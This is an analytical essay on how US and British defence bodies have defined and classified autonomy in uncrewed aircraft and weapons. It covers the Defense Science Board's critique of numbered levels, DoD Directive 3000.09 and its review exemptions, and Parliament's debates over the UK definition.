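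The advisers' report gave the example of the hope that one operator could run several uncrewed aircraft, as an air traffic controller handles many flights. But a controller never has to take over the flying, because a crewed aircraft in difficulty has a pilot aboard. The operator of several uncrewed aircraft must take over, switching from watching dots on a screen to flying a machine whose condition may be unknown. In a programme run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one operator controlled four aircraft under normal conditions, but the programme had not explored what would happen after a serious fault or a sudden change in the situation. Assigning a level to each aircraft would not reveal this problem, because it arises from the operator's workload.

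The Board also objected that levels imply discrete steps of intelligence, each harder to build than the last. It traced this idea to a misreading of Sheridan, whose list provided terms for describing how a person and a computer were sharing work at a given moment. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* likewise notes that Sheridan and Verplank never intended their list as guidance for design. The objection fits Clough's scale, which ranks aircraft by ability, but not the 1978 scale, where a very simple machine can be at the top level if nobody has a say in what it does.

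The Board also pointed out that one machine can be at several levels at once, as the patrol aircraft is, because some functions may need a person in the loop while the computer handles others alone.

Delegation changes during a mission as well. The patrol aircraft's commander might let it choose its own route over open water but require a fixed lane near a port, and might stop letting it point the camera once a boat looks suspicious. With four functions and three phases of flight, the aircraft's autonomy profile has twelve entries instead of four. A programme that aims to build "a level 4 aircraft" overlooks these changes, and the Board thought such programmes produced machines that were hard to adapt to new missions.

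The last two objections are matters of logic, so a single example is enough to establish them. The claim that levels cause brittle designs is empirical, and the Board supported it mainly with what its members saw and heard during their review. They did not compare programmes that used levels with similar programmes that did not. By their own account, the services had rushed many of these aircraft to war before anyone had worked out how to operate or staff them, which suggests another cause for the brittleness.

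### Three views of a design

The Board proposed replacing levels with an "autonomous systems reference framework". Designers and procurement officials would use it to examine a system from three views and record which tasks they had given to people and which to computers. The Board offered it as a starting point for the department to refine.

In the *cognitive echelon* view, designers consider who in the chain of command uses each function. A pilot or sensor operator moves the vehicle, points its sensors and monitors its condition. A section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles. A mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for contingencies. People and computers can divide or share any of these tasks.

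Most autonomy in 2012 helped the pilot and the sensor operator. Higher in the chain of command, staffs often matched dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets largely by hand, although the Board considered this work well suited to planning software. A scale that rates vehicles doesn't cover such software. If a program chose which strait the patrol aircraft should search, it would make an important decision without changing the aircraft's autonomy level.

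The *mission dynamics* view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination. Before take-off, software can plan the route and prepare for contingencies, and people can specify what they are delegating and set limits on it. During implementation, software can watch for failed actions and for parts of the plan that are out of date. Afterwards it can fly the vehicle back, land it and begin processing the data. The Board expected people and computers to exchange roles as events unfolded, so designers also had to plan the hand-overs.

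The third view, the *trade space*, concerns what a system loses when it gains autonomy. The Board compared autonomy to air in a balloon: it can expand what a system does, but neglecting any of five trade-offs can burst the balloon.

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against resilience in others | The system becomes brittle |
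| Plans | Efficient pursuit of a plan against thorough checks that it still makes sense | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Central control against control spread over many units | Coordination takes too many people |
| Perspectives | A close local view against a view of the whole area | Data overwhelm people and slow their decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term goals against long-term goals | People and machines stop working together well |

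These categories are more useful as prompts for a design review than as measures. They have no units, and the Board wrote that designers would need a formal measure of brittleness before they could balance fitness properly. The boundaries between the categories are also so unclear that the Board swapped the definitions of "impact" and "perspectives" in one list.

### What the Predator figures show

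The Board promised a detailed example from the use of the Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the US Air Force flew for surveillance and strikes. The report's third chapter gives only a few Predator figures, spread across the discussion of trade-offs, but they are enough to show how the framework differs from a scale.

In discussing fitness, the Board described how demand for uncrewed aircraft outgrew the plans for them. The services had expected to maintain 20 orbits, which are patrols that aircraft take turns to fill. Commanders then wanted 85, around the clock, every day, and it was not uncommon for one orbit to need 170 people. If every orbit took that many, the total would rise from 20 × 170 = 3,400 people to 85 × 170 = 14,450. The aircraft could stay at the same level on any of the numbered scales throughout this increase.

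The Predator's sensors also produced more data than people could absorb, which the Board treated as a failure to balance local and global views. The number of analysts sorting the data had to grow by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot. On responsibility, the Board reported that automatic take-off and landing could reduce 30 per cent of the cost of operating the Predator.

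Adding automatic landing to the Predator would move it up most scales, and a manager could report that as progress. The framework would list the same change as the transfer of one task, in the termination phase, from the pilot to the computer, with an expected saving. A better camera would not change the aircraft's level, but the framework would show that it could overload analysts, who don't work on the aircraft at all.

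The Board gave no source for the Predator figures, and the figures don't show that levels caused the staffing problem. Commanders wanted more surveillance, and people had to supply it. The figures do support the more modest claim that a level leaves out demands, such as staffing, that may matter more to a force than the aircraft's independence.

### What is continuous about autonomy

Two of the Board's objections to levels, that functions differ and that delegation changes over time, do not support its accompanying claim that autonomy is a continuum. Different functions can be at different discrete levels, and delegation can move between fixed levels over time, as a car changes gear. The fact that a system can be at several levels at once shows that autonomy has several dimensions, but each dimension could still have steps.

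The limits that a commander places on delegation can vary continuously, such as the time allowed for a veto, the area where the machine may act and how long the permission lasts. These limits can be measured in units, which the Board's continuum lacks.

*Illustration: a shrinking veto window.* Suppose the patrol aircraft's commander unlocks its missiles and lets it fire at a boat it has nominated unless the operator objects in time. That is level 6 on Sheridan's scale. Suppose also that the operator needs at least 2 seconds to notice a proposal, and then a further time, varying from case to case and averaging 8 seconds, to judge it and press the veto button. If the further time follows an exponential distribution, the chance that an operator who would object can do so within a window of *T* seconds is

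P(T) = 1 − e^(−(T − 2)/8) for T greater than 2, and 0 otherwise.

| Veto window | Level | Chance of a veto in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | 6 | 99.9% |
| 30 seconds | 6 | 97% |
| 10 seconds | 6 | 63% |
| 5 seconds | 6 | 31% |
| 2 seconds | 6 | 0 |
| Half a second | 6 | 0 |

The response times are invented, but any realistic ones would give the same pattern. The operator goes from almost complete control to none while the aircraft stays at level 6. If the commander removed the half-second window, the aircraft would move to level 7 or above, but nothing would change for the people in the boat.

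A heavier workload for the operator can have the same effect as a shorter window. If six proposals arrive together, each with a 60-second window, and the operator takes them in order at the same pace, the chance of deciding on the sixth in time is only about 55 per cent. Because the software and the window are the same as in the first row of the table, this case best supports the Board's complaint that levels draw attention to the computer.

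The area and duration of a permission also vary by degree. A commander might allow the aircraft to act within a square 10 kilometres on a side for one hour, or within a square 100 kilometres on a side for a day. Multiplying area by time gives 100 square-kilometre-hours in the first case and 240,000 in the second, 2,400 times as many. This is a crude measure of exposure, since boats crowd together near ports, but Sheridan's scale would give both permissions the same level.

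A supporter of the continuum could point out that changing the length of the veto window, a continuous quantity, connects levels 5, 6 and 7. With a window of zero, the aircraft acts without asking, as at level 7. With a window longer than its fuel will last, it never fires unless somebody approves early, which is level 5 in practice. This is a better argument for the continuum than the ones the Board gave, but it covers only part of the scale. Levels 7 and 8 differ in whether the computer reports every action or only when asked, which does not depend on the length of the veto window.

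### Critics and defenders

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) builds on the Board's findings. Its agreement with the Board is not independent support, because Woods sat on the task force and co-wrote the paper.

Bradshaw and colleagues drew much the same line between ability and permission, which they called self-sufficiency and self-directedness. NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. Engineers did not fully trust the rovers' abilities and feared an expensive failure, so a large team managed them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues called this under-reliance, and called the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify, over-trust. The patrol aircraft with locked missiles may be a case of under-reliance or simply of prudence, depending on how well its software distinguishes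 a minelayer from a trawler.

Bradshaw and colleagues objected that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher", since a machine can be low on one dimension, self-sufficiency, and high on the other, self-directedness, in the same situation. This objection is more damaging than the Board's, because a scale without a clear order is not even ordinal. It applies to scales that mix permission with ability. If a scale covers only permission for a single function, most people could still agree that a machine that waits for approval has less authority than one that doesn't.

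The advisers also objected that levels equate different kinds of work, make simultaneous activities look sequential, and ignore the setting. A household thermostat works well on its own at home but would fail outdoors in Antarctica, even though its level is the same. Levels also describe how people and machines divide tasks, but much of the difficulty lies in working together. An operator needs to know what a machine is doing, why, and when it will finish. A machine that performs its own task perfectly can still be hard to work with if it doesn't show any of this.

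Their article includes Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", which fits the Predator figures. According to this law, people use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace. An aircraft that is easier to fly may therefore lead to more orbits and a larger staff, roughly as the Board described.

Defenders of levels reply that designers still have to choose among definite options. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, presents the choice as which function to automate, how much, and when. The patrol aircraft's software must either wait for an approval button or start a countdown, and a programmer cannot write code for an unspecified point on a continuum. With a named level, the programmer, the operator and the tester know which of the two to expect.

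*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sided with the defenders of levels. Citing 2018 papers by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, it argued that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers study how automation affects people, can change during a mission, and concern decisions every designer must make. It said the critics' claims had been refuted. But Endsley also chaired the study's committee, which was working on research topics for the Air Force Research Laboratory, so its verdict was no more independent than the 2013 article's support for the Board.

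The reply rebuts the charge that levels must stay fixed for a whole mission. It doesn't justify assigning a single level to a whole vehicle, which was the Board's main target. Defenders who set a level for each function have largely accepted that criticism. The reply also didn't settle whether levels help designers choose well. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's article acknowledged the criticism that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered Kaber by questioning whether the existing data on human performance could support design decisions in complex workplaces.

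### What the Pentagon had adopted by 2015

The department's researchers adopted much of the Board's language. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, March 2015) presented the work of the Autonomy Community of Interest, which coordinated research across the services and DARPA. The roadmap opened with the Board's definition and three-part framework, and summed up the message as "Neither Warfighter nor machine is truly autonomous".

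The framework had less influence on how the group organised its research. Bornstein divided the work, which had a budget of $149 million for the 2015 financial year, into four technical areas: machine perception and reasoning, collaboration between people and machines, teams of machines, and testing. None is among the Board's three views, although the second area reflects the Board's concern with people. Bornstein used no numbered levels but called for designs that allow "different levels of authority, control, and collaboration", with the balance shifting as the mission required. The long-term goals for testing included a demonstration on "a fully autonomous system", although Bornstein had begun by saying that no machine truly is one.

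Named categories survived elsewhere too. The Pentagon's directive of November 2012 sorted weapons into classes, and the Defense Science Board itself still reserved the word "autonomous" for certain systems in its 2016 study. The clearest return to levels came from the office of the Air Force's chief scientist, who at the time was Endsley. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), an advisory document and not official policy, has a section headed "Levels of Autonomy" that describes six:

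| Level | What the system does |
| --- | --- |
| Fully manual | Nothing; the person performs the whole task |
| Implementation aiding | Carries out what a person has decided |
| Situation awareness support | Combines data into information that the person needs |
| Decision aiding | Lists options and rates or ranks them |
| Supervisory control | Performs the whole function while a person sets goals and can intervene |
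| Full autonomy | Performs the whole function without guidance or any possibility of intervention |

The Air Force document applied these levels to each function separately and expected them to change during a mission, which met two of the Board's objections. It also advised designers to automate only where necessary and at the lowest level that would do the job, so a higher level no longer counted as progress in itself. An officer would choose a level according to the risk, how much trust the system had earned in that situation, and whether anyone could check its performance as it worked.

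Most of the patrol aircraft's functions fit this scheme. Its weapon release is implementation aiding, its target nomination is decision aiding and its sensor control is supervisory. Navigation falls between the top two levels, because a person sets the patrol area but cannot intervene once the aircraft is in flight.

The U.S. Air Force document's example of full autonomy has a similar problem. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter watches for an impending crash, takes control at the last possible instant, levels the wings and hands the aircraft back to the pilot. For those few seconds, one function is fully autonomous in an aircraft that a person otherwise flies. Yet the document also calls for pilots to have a manual override when a system takes over to prevent a collision with terrain, and its definition of full autonomy does not allow one.

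## American and British definitions of an autonomous weapon, 2011 to 2023

In November 2012, four months after the Defense Science Board published its case against levels, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. The directive sorts weapons into classes but has no numbered scale. A weapon's class determines who must approve it before the department develops it and again before troops receive it. Within a week, Gubrud wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) that the United States had become the first country with an official policy on autonomous weapons.

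The British Ministry of Defence published its own definition in March 2011, in a discussion paper on uncrewed aircraft. The definition was so demanding that no existing aircraft met it. A weapon can therefore be autonomous under American policy but only automated under British doctrine.

### The American classes

The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override it. The US Department of Defense called weapons with an override "human-supervised" in 2012 and has called them "operator-supervised" since 2023. They must be designed to let the operator stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

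A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Only that selection has to be made by a person. The weapon itself may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in.

These classes depend only on how a weapon selects and engages targets. The patrol aircraft over the strait can plan its own route for ten hours and still be semi-autonomous, as long as the operator picks each boat it attacks. The directive thus avoids the Board's objection that one machine can be at several levels at once.

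The supervised class also improves on level 6 of Sheridan's scale, where a machine acts unless someone vetoes the action in time. An aircraft that gives its operator half a second to veto a missile launch is at level 6, but it could hardly count as operator-supervised, because nobody could stop the missile before it did damage. But the directive sets no minimum time, so testers would still have to decide how many seconds are enough.

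The definitions overlap because an autonomous weapon is one that *can* select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The patrol aircraft with locked missiles meets both descriptions, since its software could attack a boat unaided but its commander does not intend it to. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the original directive, largely settles such cases by intention. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. A navy that never meant to unlock the missiles could skip the review, but it would have to document its reasons, and a commander in the strait could not unlock them later without approval from Washington.

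### Senior review and its exemptions

Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. In 2012 they were the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics. For the first approval, they had to check that the design let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the weapon would finish an engagement within the intended time, or else stop or prompt for more input. For the second, they looked at test results, training, controls and a completed legal review.

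The table compares the exemptions in the two versions.

| Type of weapon | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Exempt | Exempt if it has no mode intended for autonomous use |
| Supervised, defending a crewed base or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack | Exempt unless it selects people as targets | Exempt against equipment, even if the weapon is somewhere else on a network |
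| Supervised, defending uncrewed vehicles or vessels | Senior review | Exempt against equipment |
| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jamming | Exempt | Exempt |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Senior review | Senior review |

The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or cyber capabilities. The exclusion of mines is awkward because an armed sea mine attacks ships that nobody has chosen individually. Whether it "selects" them is open to argument, but the department avoided the question by leaving mines out. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, explained in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

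Under the directive, a weapon that kills people without anyone approving the individual target needs approval from senior officials, who may grant it. The directive does not ban anything or require a person in the loop. Even senior officers have misunderstood this. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says that a colonel responsible for requirements in the Pentagon's counter-drone office was "simply wrong" when he said in 2021 that existing policy required a human to authorise each engagement at some point.

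When the military need is urgent, the officials may also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The 2012 waiver excluded the legal review. The US Department of Defense omitted that exception from the waiver paragraph in 2023, but a separate paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

### What changed in January 2023

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, and that experts thought it clarified the procedure without adding major new limits on development. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the original, annotated the new version paragraph by paragraph. Scharre (2023) pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment had not changed, and that a change would have been very significant because American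 diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

Much of the new material in the 2023 text concerns procedure. The original did not specify where a programme office should send a request for review, and the buying process did not require anyone to check whether a weapon needed one. The 2023 text names an office, sets up a working group to advise on doubtful cases, and requires officials to record why an exempt weapon is exempt. A flow chart lays out the questions to ask. The under secretary for research and engineering now takes part in the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the review before fielding. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs has replaced the chairman in the reviews.

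Engagements must now stay within a geographic area as well as a time frame that match the commander's intentions. These are two of the continuous limits on delegation that numbered levels leave out, and the document combines them with a threshold. An approved weapon now also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This matters because a supplier can rewrite a weapon's software after officials have approved it.

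Other changes loosened the rules. Testing no longer has to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, only to give "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre also noted that the old exemption for defensive weapons had kept people close enough to switch the weapon off by hand if it malfunctioned. The new text exempts supervised weapons defending uncrewed vessels, where nobody is aboard to do this, and does not limit that exemption to sudden or massed attacks.

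Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. It also cited a 2019 congressional report that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Programme managers may have avoided building weapons that needed review or classified them as exempt, or the reviews may have been secret. The public record gives little evidence of how well the line between weapons that need review and those that are exempt works in practice.

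### Why a duty needs a line

The department needs a cutoff even if autonomy is a smooth range, because a programme manager has to know whether to send a form to three officials for signature. Describing a weapon as "fairly autonomous" wouldn't settle that. A supporter of the continuum could still fairly object that the directive puts the cutoff at an arbitrary point.

*Illustration: a line on a smooth curve.* Suppose *x* measures how much target selection a weapon does by itself, from 0 to 1. Suppose a senior review costs 4 units of time and money and prevents, on average, 10*x* units of harm. The review is worth holding when

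10x > 4, that is, when x > 0.4.

The line exists because harm rises smoothly while a review takes a fixed 4 units. The two are equal at 0.4, but the weapon itself does not change abruptly there. If a weapon at 0.41 mistakenly goes without a review, the loss is 4.1 − 4 = 0.1 units. For a weapon at 0.9, the loss is 9 − 4 = 5 units, fifty times as much.

The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such a curve for real weapons. The curve also leaves out how people respond to a threshold. A company that wants to avoid a slow review has a reason to design a weapon at 0.39, with as much delegation as possible below the threshold, so hard cases tend to collect there.

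The directive lets some duties vary by degree. The testing required, for example, depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so a more dangerous weapon needs more of it. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both need testing, clear controls, trained operators and legal review, so the distinction between them mainly determines who must approve the weapon.

In evidence to a House of Lords committee, Professor Noam Lubell argued against relying on definitions at all. According to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, he proposed principles and rules that would apply to any system "regardless of how we define them", partly because problems may arise earlier in the targeting process, when software identifies objects. This works well for the law of armed conflict, which already applies to every weapon, but less well for an extra duty that a government wants to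 impose on only some weapons, because someone has to specify which ones.

### A missile, a gun and a loitering munition

Classifying a weapon under the directive requires answering up to four questions: whether the directive covers it, whether it can select and engage targets by itself, whether an operator can stop it in time, and whether its use is exempt.

Harpoon is an American anti-ship missile. In the usual case, a crew finds an enemy ship on radar and fires the missile towards the ship's expected position. The missile flies most of the way on its own navigation, switches on a radar seeker near the end, locks on to a ship and hits it. It is a guided munition, so the directive covers it. Used in this way, it is semi-autonomous even though nobody intervenes after launch, because the crew has already selected the target. The directive expressly lists homing munitions that lock on after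 launch as semi-autonomous, provided that the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets in its "acquisition basket", the area where it can lock on. This use of Harpoon therefore needs no senior review.

The directive does not say how high that probability must be. Suppose the seeker searches a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre, an area *A* of about 3.14 square kilometres, and other ships are scattered at random with a density of *d* per square kilometre. The chance that no other ship is in the circle is

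P = e^(−dA).

With one other ship per 100 square kilometres, *P* is about 97 per cent. In a crowded strait with 30 per 100 square kilometres, it is about 39 per cent. These figures are invented, and real ships follow lanes. The same missile is classed as "semi-autonomous" in both places, but the risk to bystanders is very different, and a programme manager could not learn that from the classification. Good procedures might still stop the crew from firing in the strait.

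Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against incoming missiles at close range. In its automatic mode, it searches for threats, identifies which objects are dangerous, tracks them and fires. It is autonomous because it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and operator-supervised because sailors can watch it and stop it. It is exempt from senior review because it protects a crewed ship against attacks that leave very little time to respond, and its targets are equipment.

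In 2012 the navy would have needed the three officials' approval to put the gun on an uncrewed vessel, but since 2023 it has not needed that approval. The directive's word for equipment is "materiel", and Scharre gave aircraft and vehicles as examples, so the exemption seems to allow a supervised weapon to shoot down an aircraft with a pilot inside.

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small winged craft that circles over an area and destroys itself on its target. Its crew programs a search area and launches it. When it detects a radar signal of a kind it has been set to attack, it dives on the transmitter. The crew has chosen an area and a type of target but may not know which radars are there, or whether there are any.

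A weapon's class depends on whether the crew has selected the target. The 2012 text let an operator select "specific target groups" but did not define the term, so the air-defence radars in a certain valley could arguably have counted as one. The US Department of Defense added a definition in 2023. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, is not. Choosing "any radar of this type" therefore does not count as selecting a target, and Harpy is autonomous in its normal use. No exemption applies, because Harpy attacks instead of defending a base, ship or vehicle, and it uses an explosive warhead. An American service would need a senior review to buy it, even if it had an abort button.

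| Weapon | Who selects the target | American class | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harpoon, fired at a chosen ship | The crew, before launch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx, in automatic mode | The gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, because of its defensive use |
| Harpy, searching an area | The munition | Autonomous | Yes |

The table also shows that a weapon's class doesn't fully determine whether it needs review. Phalanx and Harpy both select their own targets, but the Pentagon exempted Phalanx from review because of what it defends and what it shoots at.

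### What "select" and "engage" leave open

Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls the American definition the most common one, and reports that the scholar Heather Roff criticised it because "select" and "engage" are open to interpretation. The directive's glossary gives her objection some support. In 2012 it defined target selection as the *determination* that a target is to be engaged, which the 2023 version changed to the *identification* of a target for engagement. But a semi-autonomous weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets, so the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons now depends on the words "potential" and "for engagement".

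In the earlier example, the patrol aircraft tracks 200 boats, discards 199 and shows the operator one. If the operator approves it, then under the directive the operator has selected the target, because a person kept control of that decision. It would be just as natural to say the software did most of the selecting. If the operator approves every boat the software proposes, the approval adds very little, but the aircraft is still classed as semi-autonomous.

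Neither version defines "engage". The definition of an unintended engagement refers to the use of force, which suggests that engaging a target means using force against it. For Phalanx, that could begin when it fires its first round. For a missile, it might begin at launch, when the seeker locks on, or at impact. An operator who may intervene until the target is "engaged" needs to know which of these moments counts as engagement.

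Defenders of the directive can reply that a vague word may still settle most cases, just as midnight is certainly night even though nobody can name the minute when dusk ends. Harpoon fired at a chosen ship and Harpy searching an area fall on opposite sides of the line under any sensible reading of "select". Officials can sharpen the term when a doubtful case arises, as the department did with target groups. The illustration of the review's cost also supports this reply, since mistakes about weapons close to the line had small consequences.

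The reply is convincing for the weapons of 2012. It becomes weaker as software that proposes targets for quick human approval brings more weapons close to the line, because a vague word then leaves a larger share of the decisions to whoever fills in the form. Roff's objection is a good reason to define the words better, but it doesn't show that the line is useless.

### A higher bar in Britain

*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a Ministry of Defence discussion paper meant to standardise terms and provoke debate, defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Such a system can use that understanding and its view of its surroundings to choose among courses of action and bring about a desired state, without depending on human oversight. An automated system, by contrast, follows preset rules and is therefore predictable.

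The note's explanation made the definition even stricter. Autonomous systems would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need the same situational understanding as a human. No uncrewed aircraft in service or in development met this standard. A system counted as merely automated, however complex its rules, as long as someone could show that it followed them and lacked human understanding.

By this definition, a machine could attack people on its own and still not be autonomous. The UK Ministry of Defence described, under the heading "Increasing Automation", an aircraft that would fire based on its own sensors, without referring to higher human authority. It called this "only a small technical step" and thought it would be legal if the controlling system properly applied the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. It warned that such a system would be very hard to build and test,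 and said it had no intention of developing weapons without human intervention in the chain of command and control.

The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons was hard to maintain. The note classed Phalanx and C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as "fully automated" weapons, but later in the same chapter it gave C-RAM as an example of autonomous weapons that forces had already adopted.

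A system can also fall between the two British classes. Suppose the patrol aircraft recognises minelayers with an image classifier trained on thousands of photographs. Nobody can reliably predict from its code how the classifier will label a new boat, so the aircraft fits poorly under "automated". It isn't "autonomous" either, because it doesn't understand a commander's intent.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) kept the definition, now in full doctrine. It said that Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapons and had "no intention of developing them", and that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". It now classed Phalanx as automated. The doctrine also promised that British weapons would always be under human control, but it allowed automatic modes as long as a person set the parameters. A definition that no machine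 meets does little harm in a discussion paper, but a government that promises never to build such a machine gives up nothing. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* made this complaint, arguing that a narrow and futuristic definition undermined the commitment.

Wyatt added that no state was likely to want a weapon whose actions it could not predict, and that the British definition did not account for the weapons that countries were developing. The ministry partly agreed about demand, writing in its 2017 doctrine that commanders and politicians were highly unlikely to want fully autonomous systems because such systems could limit their own decisions.

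### Parliament asks for another definition

In April 2018 the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called the British definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries. The committee wanted the government to bring the definition into line within eight months, according to Article 36's *Lords AI committee*. Army Technology quoted the committee's warning that without an agreed definition Britain could end up "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It also reported the roboticist Noel Sharkey's objection that the definition set too high a threshold to be meaningful.

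The ministry answered that there was no agreed definition to adopt. In a written reply republished on Parallel Parliament, it pointed out that the UN expert group on these weapons had not reached consensus. But the committee had asked for a definition the same as or similar to other countries' definitions, and the Pentagon had used its own since 2012. Article 36, in *Shifting definitions* (2018), saw some "welcome flexibility" in a ministry concept note from that spring.

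By 2022 the ministry had changed its wording. Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022) records a question about the ministry's new policy, which required "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". The wording describes weapons by what they do, much as the American directive does, and Phalanx and Harpy both fit it. But the ministry used it to state a principle of human involvement, and the questioner asked how officers were supposed to tell whether a particular weapon was acceptable. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, a witness told a second Lords committee that the government had been "visibly uncomfortable" with the expression "autonomous weapons systems".

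That second committee, which studied AI in weapons, reported in December 2023. In its own summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, it complained that Britain had no operational definition at all, whereas the earlier problem had been a definition that was out of step. In its recommendations, reproduced in the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, the committee accepted that autonomy "exists on a spectrum" and may be present in some critical functions and not in others. It still wanted working definitions, and treated the spectrum as a reason to define the term carefully.

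The government still resisted adopting a definition, as peers complained when they debated the report in April 2024. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2024), the Labour peer Lord Browne of Ladyton said that ministers apparently used NATO's definition of "autonomous", which left words such as "desired", "goals" and "unpredictable" unexplained. He added that even a provisional definition would at least show what the government currently thought. Another speaker observed that, without a definition, Britain could assert that it neither had nor planned fully autonomous weapons.

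In June 2025 a minister was asked in the Commons about preventing harm from autonomous systems. According to Westminster Brief's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the minister replied that Britain would meet its legal obligations, was taking part in international talks on lethal autonomy, and would comply with international humanitarian law in everything it did. Those commitments apply to rifles as much as to loitering munitions, so they don't identify which weapons need special treatment.

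### Harpy under both definitions

Harpy would count as an autonomous weapon under the American definition because it can select and engage a target once it is in the air. Its use is not exempt from the review requirement, so three senior officials would have to approve it before development and again before fielding.

Under the 2011 and 2017 British definitions, an autonomous system must understand higher-level intent, such as a commander's intent to keep enemy air defences quiet until a raid has passed. Harpy has no information about the raid. If the commander called off the raid after launch, Harpy would go on searching and would dive on any matching radar, even one beside a hospital. It follows preset rules, so it is automated under these definitions, and owning it would not break Britain's promise about fully autonomous weapons. It might not even count as an uncrewed aircraft, because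 British doctrine excludes systems designed mainly to deliver a warhead and not to return.

A British purchase would still need a legal review, as any new weapon does, and lawyers could reject it or restrict its use. But the definition would add no further scrutiny for autonomy. The issue was a practical one for the Royal Air Force, which in 2011 still had ALARM, an anti-radar missile that could hang from a parachute and wait for a radar to switch on. In its note that year, the UK Ministry of Defence mentioned ALARM as a source of data for "a degree of autonomous operation" that was probably already achievable.

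## Describing functions instead of whole systems, 2014 to 2017

The American and British definitions classify Harpy differently because the American one depends on whether a person must act again after launch, and the British one on how much the machine understands. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sorts official definitions into these two groups and a third, which depends on the tasks a machine carries out by itself. The three-part division came from Scharre.

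### Three meanings of one word

Scharre set out the division in the NATO volume he edited with Williams, and in a short article for a wider audience. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) observed that "autonomous robot" might mean a robot vacuum cleaner to one person and a killer machine from a film to another. He attributed the confusion to people using one word for three separate ideas.

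The *command relationship* is the person's position in, on or out of the loop. The *type of decision* is what the machine decides. A self-driving car, for example, decides how to reach a destination chosen by its passenger.

The *complexity* of the machine is how elaborate its decision-making is, which Boulanin and Verbruggen described in more detail. A landmine follows one rule, detonating if the weight on it falls between two limits. A robot vacuum cleaner may also follow fixed rules, but it can store a map of the floor to keep track of places its sensors cannot currently reach. More elaborate machines work towards a goal or compare the value of different outcomes.

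The table describes three machines in these terms.

| Machine | Command relationship | Complexity | Type of decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armed sea mine | Out of the loop | Very simple | Whether to blow up a ship |
| Learning thermostat in an empty house | Out of the loop | Adapts to the household's habits | When to turn on the heating |
| Patrol aircraft proposing targets | In the loop | Image classifier trained on thousands of photographs | Which boat to propose for attack |

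The mine and the thermostat are equally free from human control, and the aircraft is less free than either. The mine is the least complex of the three, but its wrong decisions could do the most harm, while the thermostat's could do the least. Placing all three on a single scale misrepresents complexity if the mine ranks above the thermostat, and danger if it ranks below. A continuous spectrum therefore fails for the same reason as a ten-step ladder, since both have only one dimension.

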